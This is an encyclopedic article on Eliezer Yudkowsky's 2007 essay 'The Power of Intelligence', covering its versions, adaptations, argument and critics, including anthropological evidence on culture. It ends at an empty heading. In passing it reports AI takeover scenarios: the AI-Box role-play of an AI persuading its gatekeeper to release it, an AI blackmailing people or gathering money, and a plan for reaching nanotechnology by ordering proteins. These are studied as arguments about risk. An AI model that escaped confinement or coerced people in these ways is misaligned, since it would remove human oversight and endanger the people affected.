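# Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay "The Power of Intelligence"

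## The essay, its publication and its later use

"The Power of Intelligence" is a short essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on artificial intelligence (AI). The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a California nonprofit that Yudkowsky had co-founded, published it in 2007. Yudkowsky argues that humans get their power, meaning their ability to change the world to suit their goals, from intelligence, which also produced guns and money. He argues that people underrate what a smarter-than-human AI could do because they tend to equate intelligence with book smarts, the talent of a chess champion or a professor.

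The essay takes about four minutes to read and has no citations or data. It begins with a fable about early humans as other animals might have seen them: soft, unarmed "Squishy Things" that no observer would have picked as the future makers of nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky then turns to people who doubt that a machine could do much without a robot body or a source of money. Some of them, especially venture capitalists, had heard of the institute's plans and asked how it planned to make money. Many of the essay's assumptions come from the institute's own work and vocabulary.

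### Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute

In April 2007 *The Explosion of Intelligence*, on the blog Documenting the Coming Singularity, introduced Yudkowsky as a research fellow of the institute and shared a video of "The Human Importance of the Intelligence Explosion", a speech he had given at the Singularity Summit, the institute's yearly conference. Ronald Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, reported on the second Summit for the magazine *Reason*. About 600 people met in San Francisco that September and considered questions including whether a superintelligent machine would turn the whole Earth into computing material. Besides holding conferences, the institute did research and education, all directed at the risk of a catastrophe from very advanced AI.

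Yudkowsky's own research concerned the goals of an AI that can modify itself. He introduces the subject on his website with the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people killed now. For roughly the same reason, a mind able to rewrite itself precisely would tend to keep the goals it started with, so the goals of the first such mind could matter enormously. Yudkowsky called the attempt to give an AI goals compatible with human ones "Friendly AI". In a chapter drafted for the academic anthology *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) discusses these ideas and gives a longer version of the essay's argument. The essay itself is about what intelligence can do, whatever the intelligent being wants, and contains almost nothing about goals.

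Early on, the institute used "the Singularity" to mean the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence and its consequences. Humans have been the smartest minds since the rise of *Homo sapiens*, and Yudkowsky expected technology to produce smarter ones soon, on a historical scale. He already disliked the word because it had picked up "all sorts of unsavory connotations", and he told readers that his kind of Singularity had little to do with Moore's Law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip.

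The related term "intelligence explosion" is older. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good proposed that a machine able to design better machines would start a run of self-improvement and leave human abilities far behind. Yudkowsky explained the mechanism in a five-minute conference talk in 2007, which he keeps on his website with older pieces such as *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002). Intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. If engineers invented a brain-computer interface that made its users much smarter, those users would probably design the next interface, and the people who got that one would design a still better one. The purest case is an AI that rewrites its own source code. Yudkowsky compares the process to a pen balanced on one end, which falls the rest of the way once it tilts a little.

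The first part of that talk restates the essay, including the joke that social skills reside in the brain and not the kidneys. The loop comes afterwards and is not in the essay, where Yudkowsky mentions the Singularity once, in passing, and never describes a machine improving itself. A reader can therefore reject the intelligence explosion and still accept the essay's argument that an AI smarter than people, however engineers built it, would be powerful.

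Many people rejected Yudkowsky's ideas altogether. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the interviewer counts Yudkowsky among the smart people whose beliefs he finds preposterous, and recalls that their first conversation, an online video interview in 2008, went badly.

### Date and versions

Yudkowsky published *The Power of Intelligence* in 2007, as the copyright notice on his website's copy shows, but the exact day is uncertain. The copy on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute) is undated. The copy on LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky started in 2009, is dated 1 January 2007, but this looks like a placeholder. Three of his other early pieces on the site are also dated 1 January, in 2003, 2005 and 2006, and a line at the foot of the essay links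 to a first publication elsewhere.

All three copies must differ from the text published in 2007 in at least one place. Each names the Machine Intelligence Research Institute where Yudkowsky describes investors asking how the institute would commercialize a true AI. The institute kept its original name until January 2013, according to *Minds*, Rob Bensinger's introduction to part of a later collection of Yudkowsky's essays.

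Someone evidently replaced the Singularity Institute's name in older texts with its new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The abstract of *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2010 paper by Yudkowsky and colleagues, includes the words "The Singularity Institute aims to reduce the risk of a catastrophe", but the corresponding sentence in MIRI's current copy begins with the new name. In the current version of the five-minute talk, Yudkowsky tells a 2007 audience about "my nonprofit, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute".

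The LessWrong text departs further from the other two. In the older wording, people's first reaction to the word "intelligence" often determines their reaction to "the Singularity"; the newer wording replaces "the Singularity" with "the notion of an intelligence explosion". Bensinger explains that Yudkowsky came to favor Good's term because it helped to distinguish his views from other predictions about the future, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil's thesis of exponential technological progress. The remaining changes are copy-edits. The newer text changes "poisonous venoms" to "toxic venoms", removes a mistaken "The" from the film title *Rain Man*, and drops the spelling "grey", which the older text mixes with "gray".

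The change from "Singularity" to "intelligence explosion" is the only revision that affects the essay's meaning, and it does so only slightly. In the institute's early usage, a brain implant that made people far smarter would have counted as the Singularity even if no runaway process followed, whereas an intelligence explosion requires one. Someone who reads the essay on LessWrong could therefore mistake it for a defense of self-improving AI in particular.

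### Reprints and adaptations

Yudkowsky's website offers the essay under a Creative Commons license that lets anyone copy it, provided they credit him and do not change the text. The site also has his other short introductions, including an account of the "AI-Box Experiment", a 2002 role-playing test in which Yudkowsky played an AI confined to a text channel and tried to persuade a human gatekeeper to let him out. He ran it twice, staking $10 the first time and $20 the second, and kept the conversations secret. He called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". The test and the essay both address the doubt that a mind that could only communicate would have much effect on the world, though the essay does so by analogy with human history.

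The essay reached a different readership in 2015 through *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, a large collection of Yudkowsky's blog writing. The contents page on the website ReadTheSequences lists it as an interlude in the third book, *The Machine in the Ghost*, between Bensinger's introduction on minds and a series of twelve essays on evolution. The position suits the essay's fable about lions, wolves and Squishy Things, because Bensinger ends his introduction by proposing to ask what evolution, "our own designer", can teach people about themselves.

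The essay serves a different purpose in the collection, which Bensinger describes as a book about human rationality in which AI is useful mainly as a source of simple illustrations. The gibe at people who think an AI needs a robot body was part of a defense of the institute's whole purpose in 2007, but in the book it comes between discussions of what minds are and how natural selection built them. Bensinger adds that, as of 2015, technology forecasters and AI researchers had reached no consensus on Yudkowsky's views about the future of AI. Few readers argued with the essay itself. It has six comments on LessWrong, compared with 101 for "A Fable of Science and Politics", which Yudkowsky wrote in December 2006.

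The most elaborate adaptation is an animated film by the YouTube channel Rational Animations. The film uses the essay's text unchanged as its script. The channel's founder says in *Introducing Rational Animations* that he and his girlfriend started it to spread ideas about rationality and effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with given resources. The channel's representative on the Effective Altruism Forum, who posts as Writer, presents the film as one of a pair. The other, *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*, is also adapted from Yudkowsky and is about the orthogonality thesis, the claim that high intelligence can serve almost any goal.

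Writer pairs the essay's premise, that intelligence brings great power, with one the essay leaves out, that a powerful AI need not share human values. Together, Writer says, the two insights are "cause for concern". Writer gives the familiar example of an AI that sets out to make as many paperclips as possible and uses up the Earth in doing so, then adds that programmers could not at present reliably give an AI even that goal. A company that tried to build a paperclip maximizer would instead get a mind with goals nobody chose. The film's maker recalls finding the essay invigorating on first reading and only later being troubled by the thought of an alien intelligence taking the planet apart. That image does not appear in Yudkowsky's text, and it depends on the second premise.

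### The argument in later writing

Contributors to LessWrong once planned an academic paper on the Singularity, and their draft survives on the LessWrong Wiki as the page *Singularity paper*. Its latest references date from 2009. The page lists the essay among Yudkowsky's works that could help in building the argument, and the first section after the abstract is titled "The Power of Intelligence". The contributors open that section with the essay's claim that humans developed language and advanced technology "by virtue of our general intelligence". They then add a point Yudkowsky had not made, that people learn skills and teach them to others, and that once natural selection had produced minds able to sustain a culture, culture took over and moved much faster than evolution. Intelligence still comes first in this account, but culture is responsible for most of the visible achievement. The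 contributors seem to have seen no conflict between the two explanations, but several later critics of the wider thesis have thought the difference decisive.

The LessWrong post *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* says that rationalists, as members of the site's community often call themselves, have a fairly strong norm of improving their intelligence in preference to physical attributes such as strength. It says they often justify this norm with Yudkowsky's argument about how humans became the dominant species. The post itself holds that humans are more powerful than other animals because they are both smarter and better coordinated.

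Other writers opened with much the same argument without mentioning Yudkowsky's essay. In 2009 the website Edge asked a group of scientists and thinkers its annual question, "What will change everything?" The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) began his answer, *Superintelligence*, by claiming that humanity owes its dominant position to the ingenuity of its brains rather than to strong muscles or sharp teeth. He too warned against reading "intelligence" narrowly, writing that he meant "not just book-smarts but also creativity, social intuition, wisdom, etc." Bostrom co-edited the anthology for which Yudkowsky had drafted his chapter, so the two men certainly knew each other's work. But nothing in the answer shows that Bostrom took the point from the essay, so it is safer to treat the close likeness as a parallel.

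Bostrom also differs from Yudkowsky. He spends several paragraphs on ways to raise human intelligence, from infant nutrition and better drugs to spreadsheets, and he counts scientific journals and the patent system as means of improving intelligence collectively. He calls it an open question whether superintelligence would turn out well or badly. A later magazine article, GOOD's *Why the Fuss About Intelligence*, is closer in spirit to Yudkowsky's essay. It defines human intelligence as every useful skill that people perform with their brains and credits it with skyscrapers, economies and nuclear weapons. Such a broad definition makes the conclusion rather easy to reach, and Yudkowsky's broad use of the word has the same problem.

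Yudkowsky returned to the theme in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book he wrote with Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. Its first chapter, "Humanity's Special Power", defines intelligence more carefully than the essay does. According to the chapter's online supplement, also titled *Humanity's Special Power*, the chapter also discusses whether machines can really become smarter than humans and whether there is a practical limit to how smart anything can get. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) gives the core argument that intelligence made humans the dominant species on Earth and that a greater intelligence would take that position from them.

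In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares return to two doubts about AI that the essay addressed. On the question of where an AI would get money, they cite the case of a language model with an account on X that asked its audience for funds to hire a server and came to hold more than $50 million in cryptocurrency. To the objection that software has no body, they reply that it could pay or blackmail people to act for it.

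Yudkowsky's purpose has changed more than his premise that intelligence is powerful. In 2007 he wrote of what would follow if his institute "successfully builds a true AI", and suggested that intelligence might deliver cures for cancer and aging. The 2025 book urges governments to stop anyone from building a superintelligence, arguing that developers cannot control the goals their training methods produce. This claim about control has met more resistance than the premise about intelligence. In The Argument's review of the book, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the reviewer complains that Yudkowsky and Soares leave several of their premises undefended, but thinks they open with their strongest argument and agrees that a superintelligence could probably kill everyone.

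## What the essay argues

Almost half of the essay is a story, and Yudkowsky states his argument outright only near the end. He begins by describing the human brain as three pounds of wet, wrinkled tissue that most people would step around if they saw it in the street. Aristotle thought it cooled the blood. The brain looks neither powerful nor dangerous, and the first observers in the story wrongly conclude the same about the animals that have it.

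### The fable

Yudkowsky describes the world of five million years ago, when predators had teeth and claws, and their prey had shells, horns, venom and camouflage. If one species grew a shell or became poisonous, another evolved to crack the shell or tolerate the poison. Each species kept to its own niche, and nothing in hundreds of millions of years suggested that any of them could win outright.

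The essay then introduces humans as "Squishy Things", seen by a narrator who knows only life before them. The narrator says they will never cut stone, because that takes steel, and their bodies can neither excrete steel nor get hot enough to melt metal. The narrator also says they will never alter DNA, because their fingers are far too large to grip it. These claims about their bodies are true, but the predictions are wrong because the narrator considers only what a body can do directly, and so never thinks of a furnace or a test tube.

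The narrator's last objection is about time, and Yudkowsky makes it with a joke about Planck intervals. A Planck interval is a unit of time from fundamental physics, about 5.4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, so a year has about 6 × 10⁵⁰ of them. In MIRI's copy of the essay, the narrator gives this figure in words, then adds that nothing ever happens in less than 6 × 10⁵⁶ Planck intervals, which is a million years.

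The narrator mistakes the speed of evolution for a limit on all change. A minimum of a million years is a sensible rule of thumb for natural selection, which cannot work faster than animals breed. If a generation lasts 20 years, a million years holds 50,000 generations. This is why the narrator allows at least ten million years for flight between continents and remarks that "no one could have that much sex". But people went from the first powered airplane in 1903 to the Moon in 1969, which took 66 years, or about one fifteen-thousandth of the supposed minimum.

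The forecast was less wrong than the rule behind it. By the essay's dates, the Squishy Things appeared at most five million years ago, so the forecast of ten million years was too long by a factor of at least two. Evolution did need millions of years to produce a human brain. Change sped up afterwards, though critics who credit culture would say brains were not the only cause.

### From the savanna to the Internet

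Yudkowsky asks the reader to explain again why an AI could do nothing interesting over the Internet without a robot body. Someone who objects that the AI has no hands is reasoning much like the narrator, who objected that the Squishy Things had no steel.

Yudkowsky answers three more objections. Some people say that success takes more than intelligence, and he replies that charisma also comes from the brain. Others say that intelligence is no match for a gun, and he points out that guns are a product of intelligence. Others ask where an AI would get money, and he replies that the first humans had none either. Humans invented money, and it works only because they keep believing in it. Bees don't, so they won't sell honey for it.

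Yudkowsky then asks why the power of intelligence is so hard to take seriously. A trip to Mars excites people, but if someone promises a trip to Mars together with a final theory of physics, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis (an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers) and cures for obesity, cancer, aging and stupidity, "it just sounds wrong". Yudkowsky thinks people balk because they cannot picture one process doing such different things, even though intelligence has already cured smallpox, built airplanes, cultivated wheat and tamed fire.

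A later reference article, *General intelligence*, offers a possible explanation. Tasks that look unrelated may share much of the underlying mental work, so a species that got better at the shared part would improve at all of them. For example, a ship's captain and a smith would seem to an ancient Greek to do entirely different work, but someone who knew about the brain might notice that both jobs need long sequences of planned actions and constant adjustment of hand movements. The article presents this as a hypothesis and calls the example hugely oversimplified.

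The essay ends by comparing intelligence to electricity, saying that intelligence is just as real but more powerful and more dangerous. Yudkowsky writes that scientists do not yet understand how intelligence works, but that their ignorance is a fact about them, not about intelligence. He and Soares still hold this view in *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book. They point out there that many basic tools of psychology and neuroscience are only a few decades old.

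The comparison suggests that engineers would have to understand intelligence deeply before they could build a generator for it. Yudkowsky had already considered another possibility in 2006, that researchers might accumulate working algorithms until they had an intelligent program without knowing why it worked. Today's language models, which developers train on vast amounts of data, are much closer to this second possibility.

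### The argument in steps

Without the story, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Early humans had no natural weapons or armor that would explain their later power.
2. Humans nevertheless came to do things that no other species can do.
3. What made the difference was intelligence, in a broad sense that includes social skill and creativity.
4. Guns, money and machines are therefore products of intelligence and not independent rivals to it.
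5. An observer who knew only the world before humans would have seen no route to any of these things, and would have been wrong to conclude that there was none.
6. In general, then, an observer's failure to see a route is no evidence that none exists.
7. People who see no way for a smarter-than-human AI to act without a body, weapons or money are in that observer's position.
8. The lack of a body, weapons or money therefore does not bound what such an AI could do.

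Steps 1 to 4 make the historical claim that intelligence produced the other sources of human power. This is hard to dispute for guns and money, since people invented both, but it is less convincing as a reply to the original objection. Someone who says that intelligence is no match for a gun usually means that an unarmed genius will lose to a thug with a pistol, which is true. Yudkowsky explains where guns came from, but developing them took a great many people centuries, and the genius has only a few seconds. An AI would not have to invent guns or bank accounts, but the people who own them would want to keep them.

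Step 6 is too strong as it stands. A failed search for a route is some evidence that none exists, but how much depends on how good the search was. Suppose a route is as likely to exist as not, and someone looks for one and finds nothing. If the search had a 90 percent chance of finding an existing route, the probability that there is one falls from 50 percent to about 9 percent. If it had only a 10 percent chance, the probability falls to about 47 percent. The narrator has never seen a mind design anything, so the narrator's failure to find a route is almost no evidence against one. Modern doubters can search better because they know a good deal of physics and can draw on thousands of years of human invention, but they still can't search as well as a mind much smarter than theirs.

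Some limits on intelligence also follow from what we know, not from a lack of imagination. *General intelligence* gives the example of a cryptographic hash, a scrambled fingerprint that a computer can easily make from a text. If the method is secure, no mind that fits inside the physical universe could work backwards from the fingerprint to a long random text. The article argues that humans are far more general than chimpanzees but still can't solve everything, and that the same would be true of a superintelligence.

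Step 7 relies on an analogy that is weakest when it comes to having a body. The Squishy Things had fingers, even if these were "too weak to break a tree", whereas an AI on the Internet would have to work through people or remotely controlled machines. This is probably enough to do something interesting, which is all that Yudkowsky's rhetorical question strictly requires.

The conclusion in step 8 is sound if it means only that these particular lacks set no known limit. It does not show that the AI will succeed. Yudkowsky came close to this difficulty in *Surprised by Brains*, a November 2008 dialogue that reworks the fable. Two agents who have never seen an intelligence argue about what the new "humans" might do. The Skeptic supposes that brains may be 50 percent faster than natural selection at producing complex designs, and the Believer says a thousand times faster. The Skeptic then asks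 how brains could build anything without ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins. The Believer answers, "They'll think of a way", and the Skeptic complains that this treats brains as magic fairy dust.

The Believer turned out to be right about humans, but someone could give the same answer about any mind and any obstacle. One reader called the dialogue a brilliant parable about possibility that had no bearing on probability. Yudkowsky largely agreed. He said he chose his analogies carefully, using knowledge the analogies themselves did not contain, and he meant this one mainly to help avoid "absurdity bias", the tendency to reject an idea because it sounds ridiculous.

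Yudkowsky put the inference more carefully a few days later, in *Recursion, Magic*. He recalls that Victorians who tried to imagine the future thought of flying machines and gigantic engines, but hardly of nanotechnology. He concludes that someone who builds a mind smarter than their own should expect "a significant probability of being surprised". He was writing about an AI that improves itself, but this would be a better last step for the essay's argument too. It gives people a reason not to rely on an AI's lack of hands or money to limit it, without claiming that the AI will find a way around either.

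### Book smarts and the g factor

The essay explains in only a few lines why people underrate intelligence. Yudkowsky gives a longer explanation in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008), his chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The August 2006 draft of the chapter has a section called "Underestimating the power of intelligence", with early versions of the essay's jokes about guns, money and mice.

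People use the word "intelligence" for two different things. One is the g factor, a statistical summary of how people differ from one another. The psychologist Charles Spearman inferred it from the fact that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In the example in *General intelligence*, students' marks in French and English had a correlation of 0.67, where 1 is a perfect match. A single score drawn from all their tests had a correlation of 0.88 with the French marks.

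Intelligence can also mean the general ability that nearly all humans have and other species lack. Yudkowsky compares differences in the g factor among humans to "millimeter height differences among a species of giants". Measuring the giants would show which one is tallest, but not why they are all so much taller than mice. *General intelligence* gives the similar example of an engineer trying to build the first airplane, who should ask how birds stay in the air at all and would learn little from a "Fly-Q" that ranks pigeons by how well they fly.

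Yudkowsky argues that people underrate intelligence when they equate it with the g factor. They compare a starving professor with an IQ of 160 to a billionaire executive with an IQ of 120 and conclude that intelligence counts for little, overlooking that both are far more intelligent than a chimpanzee. Even the phrase "artificial superintelligence" may suggest a machine that is brilliant at chess and mathematics, when it could also be superhumanly persuasive or good at long-term strategy. He doesn't think replacing Einstein with a political genius such as Bismarck helps much, because the whole range from "village idiot" to either man is a small dot on the scale from amoeba to human. He used the same scale in the Summit talk that Documenting the Coming Singularity shared in 2007.

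The distinction answers the examples of the professor and the executive, but it cannot show that anything ranks above humans on the scale of intelligence. Critics have also questioned whether there is a single scale. In a passage quoted in The New Atlantis, the technology writer Kevin Kelly points out that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a 2026 philosophy paper, applies a similar idea to machines and warns that an excellent result on one kind of task, such as an IQ test, does not show broad ability.

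Yudkowsky can accept most of this. His argument requires only that humans have a much wider range of abilities than other animals and that an AI could exceed humans in the abilities that bring power, not that we can rank the octopus and the squirrel. But a machine far better than people at mathematics could still be poor at persuasion.

Explaining why people disagree with a claim does not prove the claim. Many doubters may indeed be thinking of book smarts, but that is not evidence about what an AI could do. *General intelligence* also cautions that arguments about people's psychology provide no data about the world.

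### What counts as intelligence

Yudkowsky's broad use of "intelligence" can be criticized for covering too much. A commenter on LessWrong quoted his joke about charisma and the kidneys and reasonably asked whether everything the brain does is intelligence. The brain also controls breathing and produces hunger and fear, so charisma's location in the brain doesn't show that it is part of intelligence.

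The best reply is that charisma, unlike a breathing reflex, involves finding a route to a goal, because a charming person has to guess what others think and choose words that will persuade them. This works well for social skill but less well for enthusiasm and education, which "The Power of Intelligence" also lists among the mental qualities that help people succeed. Enthusiasm is closer to wanting something than to knowing how to get it, and education comes largely from other people. If all of these count as intelligence, claiming that intelligence explains human success amounts to little more than saying that the explanation is somewhere in people's heads.

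Yudkowsky later tried to define intelligence more exactly. The computer scientist Shane Legg had already collected 71 definitions, according to *Economic Definition of Intelligence*, a post on LessWrong, and Yudkowsky added his own in October 2008. He begins with "optimization power", meaning how strongly a system pushes the world toward outcomes it prefers. A system that reliably achieves an outcome in the best 1/1,024 of all possible outcomes has 10 bits of optimization power, because 1,024 is 2 to the tenth power. Intelligence is then optimization power divided by the resources used or by the earlier work that went into designing the system, according to the LessWrong summary of *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*. There is no agreed way to add up resources such as brain tissue, computer chips and time.

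The "cross-domain" part of the definition matters most for the essay. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, could plan only in terms of legal moves. *General intelligence* describes a hypothetical, more general system that is also trying to win, and that learns that its opponent is human, that humans play worse when tired, and that a telephone call at night would wake him. This system wins partly by acting outside the game. The essay calls this the power "to search paths through the great web of causality".

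In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as predicting the world and steering it. In *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Reason's reviewer objects that this definition assumes the book's conclusion. If intelligence includes steering, any sufficiently intelligent system shapes the world by definition. But an economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict a traffic jam without clearing it.

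Yudkowsky and Soares have a good reply in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, also in the book's supplement. They define intelligence by what it does, as a physicist might define an engine as anything that turns other kinds of energy into motion, from a rocket to a hamster wheel. Readers who prefer another definition may use it, since "words are just words". They add that predicting well takes some steering. To predict the world better, a physicist has to plan experiments, get stronger magnets when the first ones fail, and decide what to think about next.

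This answers the charge of circularity, because a definition cannot make a machine exist. The reviewer still has a narrower point, that a system may plan its own experiments without being able to control much else. The reviewer says a weather model that could run experiments would make better forecasts but still could not control the weather. Finding out whether a given AI steers the world requires examining that AI. The reviewer's answer is that language models cannot act in the world, but this is out of date now that developers train them to use software and carry out long tasks.

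The objection applies only partly to the 2007 essay. Yudkowsky does not mention prediction and steering there, but he describes intelligence as the power to find a road to the seemingly impossible, which is different from traveling it. The Squishy Things in the fable did both, so their example doesn't show how separate the two abilities might be in a machine.

Another early criticism, the blogger Dale Carrico's *A Quick Comment on "Intelligence" and Politics* (2007), answers the Singularity movement and its gurus and does not mention the essay. Carrico writes that intelligence serves many ends that nobody can reduce to one, and that talk of superintelligence often makes more sense if one reads "class advantage" for "intelligence". His complaint that enthusiasts picture intelligence as "a dull numbers-cruncher" is close to Yudkowsky's complaint about book smarts. His political criticism applies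 best to people who claim to be cleverer than their neighbors, but the essay is about an ability that those neighbors also have.

### Self-improvement and goals

Yudkowsky's five-minute talk of 2007 describes the feedback loop of self-improvement, which the essay lacks, and a specific route from thought to physical power. In this scenario, an AI that thinks much faster than people works out how proteins fold and emails a DNA sequence to a laboratory that makes proteins to order. The proteins arrive by courier and assemble themselves into a tiny machine, which builds better machines, and within days the AI has advanced nanotechnology.

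This is more persuasive than just saying that the AI will think of something, but it also gives critics more to attack, since every step has to work. DeepMind's AlphaFold has since predicted the shapes of most known proteins, and no such machine has followed. But AlphaFold doesn't make its own plans, so its record is evidence only about the first step.

In the talk, Yudkowsky asks what an AI would do with such technology. He suggests that it might feed the hungry or wipe out the human species, and says the outcome would probably depend on how the AI was made. All humans share roughly the same mental design, whereas "AI" covers every other kind of mind that someone could build. In the 2006 draft, he writes that two AIs might have less in common than a person has with a petunia. In the essay, which has no equivalent passage, Yudkowsky calls intelligence dangerous but gives no reason to think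 a powerful AI would be more likely to do harm than to cure cancer.

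## Does human power come from intelligence or from culture?

Near the end of his essay, Yudkowsky places the power that cured smallpox and reached the Moon in each reader's brain, "only a few centimeters behind their own eyes". Some anthropologists instead attribute human dominance to cumulative culture, the knowledge and technique that build up over generations beyond what one person could invent. In their account, people learn nearly everything they know from others, improve a little of it and pass it on, so no single brain has the power the essay describes. Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans succeed through "collective brains" rather than innate intelligence.

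### Explorers who starved

Henrich relies heavily on stories of capable explorers who starved where local people lived well. In 1845 Sir John Franklin, an experienced Arctic traveler, set out with two ships to find the Northwest Passage. Smithsonian Magazine puts the number of officers and crew at 129. According to *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011), no British polar expedition had been better equipped, and the ships carried a large library and three years' food. Ice trapped them at King William Island in 1846. When food ran short, the men left on foot, and all of them died of starvation and scurvy, perhaps made worse by lead from their tinned food.

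The Netsilik, an Inuit people, had lived on the island for almost a thousand years, and the name of its main harbor means "lots of fat". Boyd and colleagues describe what a stranded sailor would have had to work out. The winter months average between −25 and −35 °C, so he needs a fitted parka. The best ones are made from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness, and sewn with caribou sinew. There are no trees, so he heats his snow house with a carved soapstone lamp that burns seal fat through a moss wick. To get the fat, he has to find a seal's breathing hole under the snow, smell it to check that a seal still uses it, and probe its shape with a curved piece of antler. He then hangs a bit of down over the opening, waits, sometimes for hours, until the down moves, and strikes with a harpoon. The antler comes from a caribou, which he can kill only with a powerful bow,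 and he has to make the bow from driftwood. The sailor would have needed all of these techniques.

The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen reached the same island in 1903. He asked the Netsilik to teach him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and he and his crew survived two winters there.

Franklin's case is an imperfect test because his men were sick, and there were more than a hundred of them in a poor region where the Inuit lived in small groups, so even skilled hunters might not have fed them all. The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are better evidence. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed the older members of this isolated people, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. For about 40 years they had no kayaks, bows or fishing spears. They remembered that these tools existed but could not make them, and their numbers fell. When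 Inuit from Baffin Island arrived around 1862 with the missing tools, the Polar Inuit adopted them at once. The Polar Inuit were at home in the Arctic and had nearly two generations to experiment, so their failure to reinvent the tools is harder to blame on unfamiliar surroundings or lack of time.

These cases compare people who have the knowledge with equally intelligent people who lack it. They show that intelligence alone is not enough, but they can't show how much it matters, because it doesn't vary between the groups. Learning the knowledge does take intelligence, since no chimpanzee could ever learn what Amundsen learned in two winters.

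Henrich (2023), in *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human*, compares humans with less intelligent animals. In 1854 a party of 27 Americans tried to cross the Isthmus of Darien in Panama without local help. Their only fishhook broke, they poisoned themselves on plants and a toad, and six died before a British party with Cuna guides found the rest. Howler and spider monkeys live well in the same forest, and Henrich thinks that even monkeys from elsewhere would outlast untaught humans there. He may be right about survival, but the monkeys have never done more than survive, and Yudkowsky's essay is about the power to change the world.

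### The long delay before farming

If human power comes from the brain, it is also odd that this power took so long to appear. *Homo sapiens* fossils from about 300,000 years ago already show brain sizes in or near the modern range, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago and writing about 5,000 years ago.

Henrich's explanation is that larger and better connected populations improve their techniques faster and can keep more complex ones going, whereas small, scattered groups lose skills, as the Polar Inuit did. He also reverses the essay's order of events, arguing that cumulative culture began well over a million years ago and drove the growth of the brain, because people with bigger brains could store and pass on more of what their group knew.

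The delay before farming is evidence against the idea that a modern brain quickly produces modern technology, but modern technology could still require a modern brain. The delay is also a problem for Henrich, since by his dates culture had been accumulating for a million years before anyone farmed. And humans were already powerful before they farmed. Boyd and colleagues note that foragers had reached Australia by 45,000 years ago, the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 and almost the southern tip of South America by 13,000, a wider range than that of any other land vertebrate.

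### Toddlers and apes

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested whether humans simply have more general intelligence than other apes. They gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The physical tasks included following a hidden reward, comparing quantities and using a stick to fetch something out of reach. The social tasks included copying a solution, following someone's gaze and working out what a person was trying to do. If general intelligence were the whole difference, the children should have led by about the same margin on both kinds of task.

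| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Inferring a hidden reward from noise | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Using a stick as a tool | 23% | 74% | 38% |

The children matched the chimpanzees on the physical tasks but scored about twice as high on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with one another, and that children use these skills to learn everything else.

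Herrmann and colleagues also mention the possibility that humans are set apart by a general grasp of hidden causes, including other people's thoughts. The children beat both ape species on the three tasks about cause and effect that did not require them to handle a tool. This explanation would again make reasoning central to the difference between humans and apes. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so the toddlers were matching much older animals, and human adults would do far better. Herrmann and colleagues credit culture with most of that later growth, but testing children at one age can't separate what they learn from how their brains mature.

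The result is a problem for the view that intelligence is a single quantity that humans have more of, but less so for the essay, which counts social skill as part of intelligence.

### A wheel that nobody understood

Maxime Derex, Boyd and their colleagues tested whether people can improve a tool without understanding it. They used a wheel that rolled down a sloping track about a meter long. Each of its four spokes had a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, which allows 20,736 arrangements. The wheel goes faster when the weights are close to the axle and when its center of mass starts in the right place, but the best design is a compromise between the two.

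Seventy French university students took part in 14 chains of five. Each student had five tries and saw the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds. The average speed on the final try rose from 123.6 meters per hour for the first students to 145.7 for the fifth. The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154. To test their understanding, each student then looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would win. Scores did not improve along the chain, with the first students averaging 4.60 correct answers and the fifth 4.47. Guessing would have scored about 3.3, since "no difference" was also an allowed answer.

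Another 70 students could also pass on a written theory of up to 340 characters. This made little difference to the speed, and understanding again barely changed. Many theories covered only one of the two factors, and students who inherited one of these understood that factor better and the other worse.

Olivier Morin, a researcher who was not involved in the experiment, told Scientific American (*Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*) that an imperfect understanding is still an understanding. The students avoided changes that would obviously slow the wheel, rather than tinkering at random. The experiment also had no version in which one person made all 25 attempts, so we can't tell whether a chain of five did better than one persistent student would have. Students could also measure each design's exact speed on the track within a minute. People could improve a bow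 similarly, by seeing how far it shoots, but it's hard to see how they could have reached the Moon that way. The engineers behind the Moon landings used explicit theories of motion, although most had learned these from other people.

### Pinker's case for intelligence

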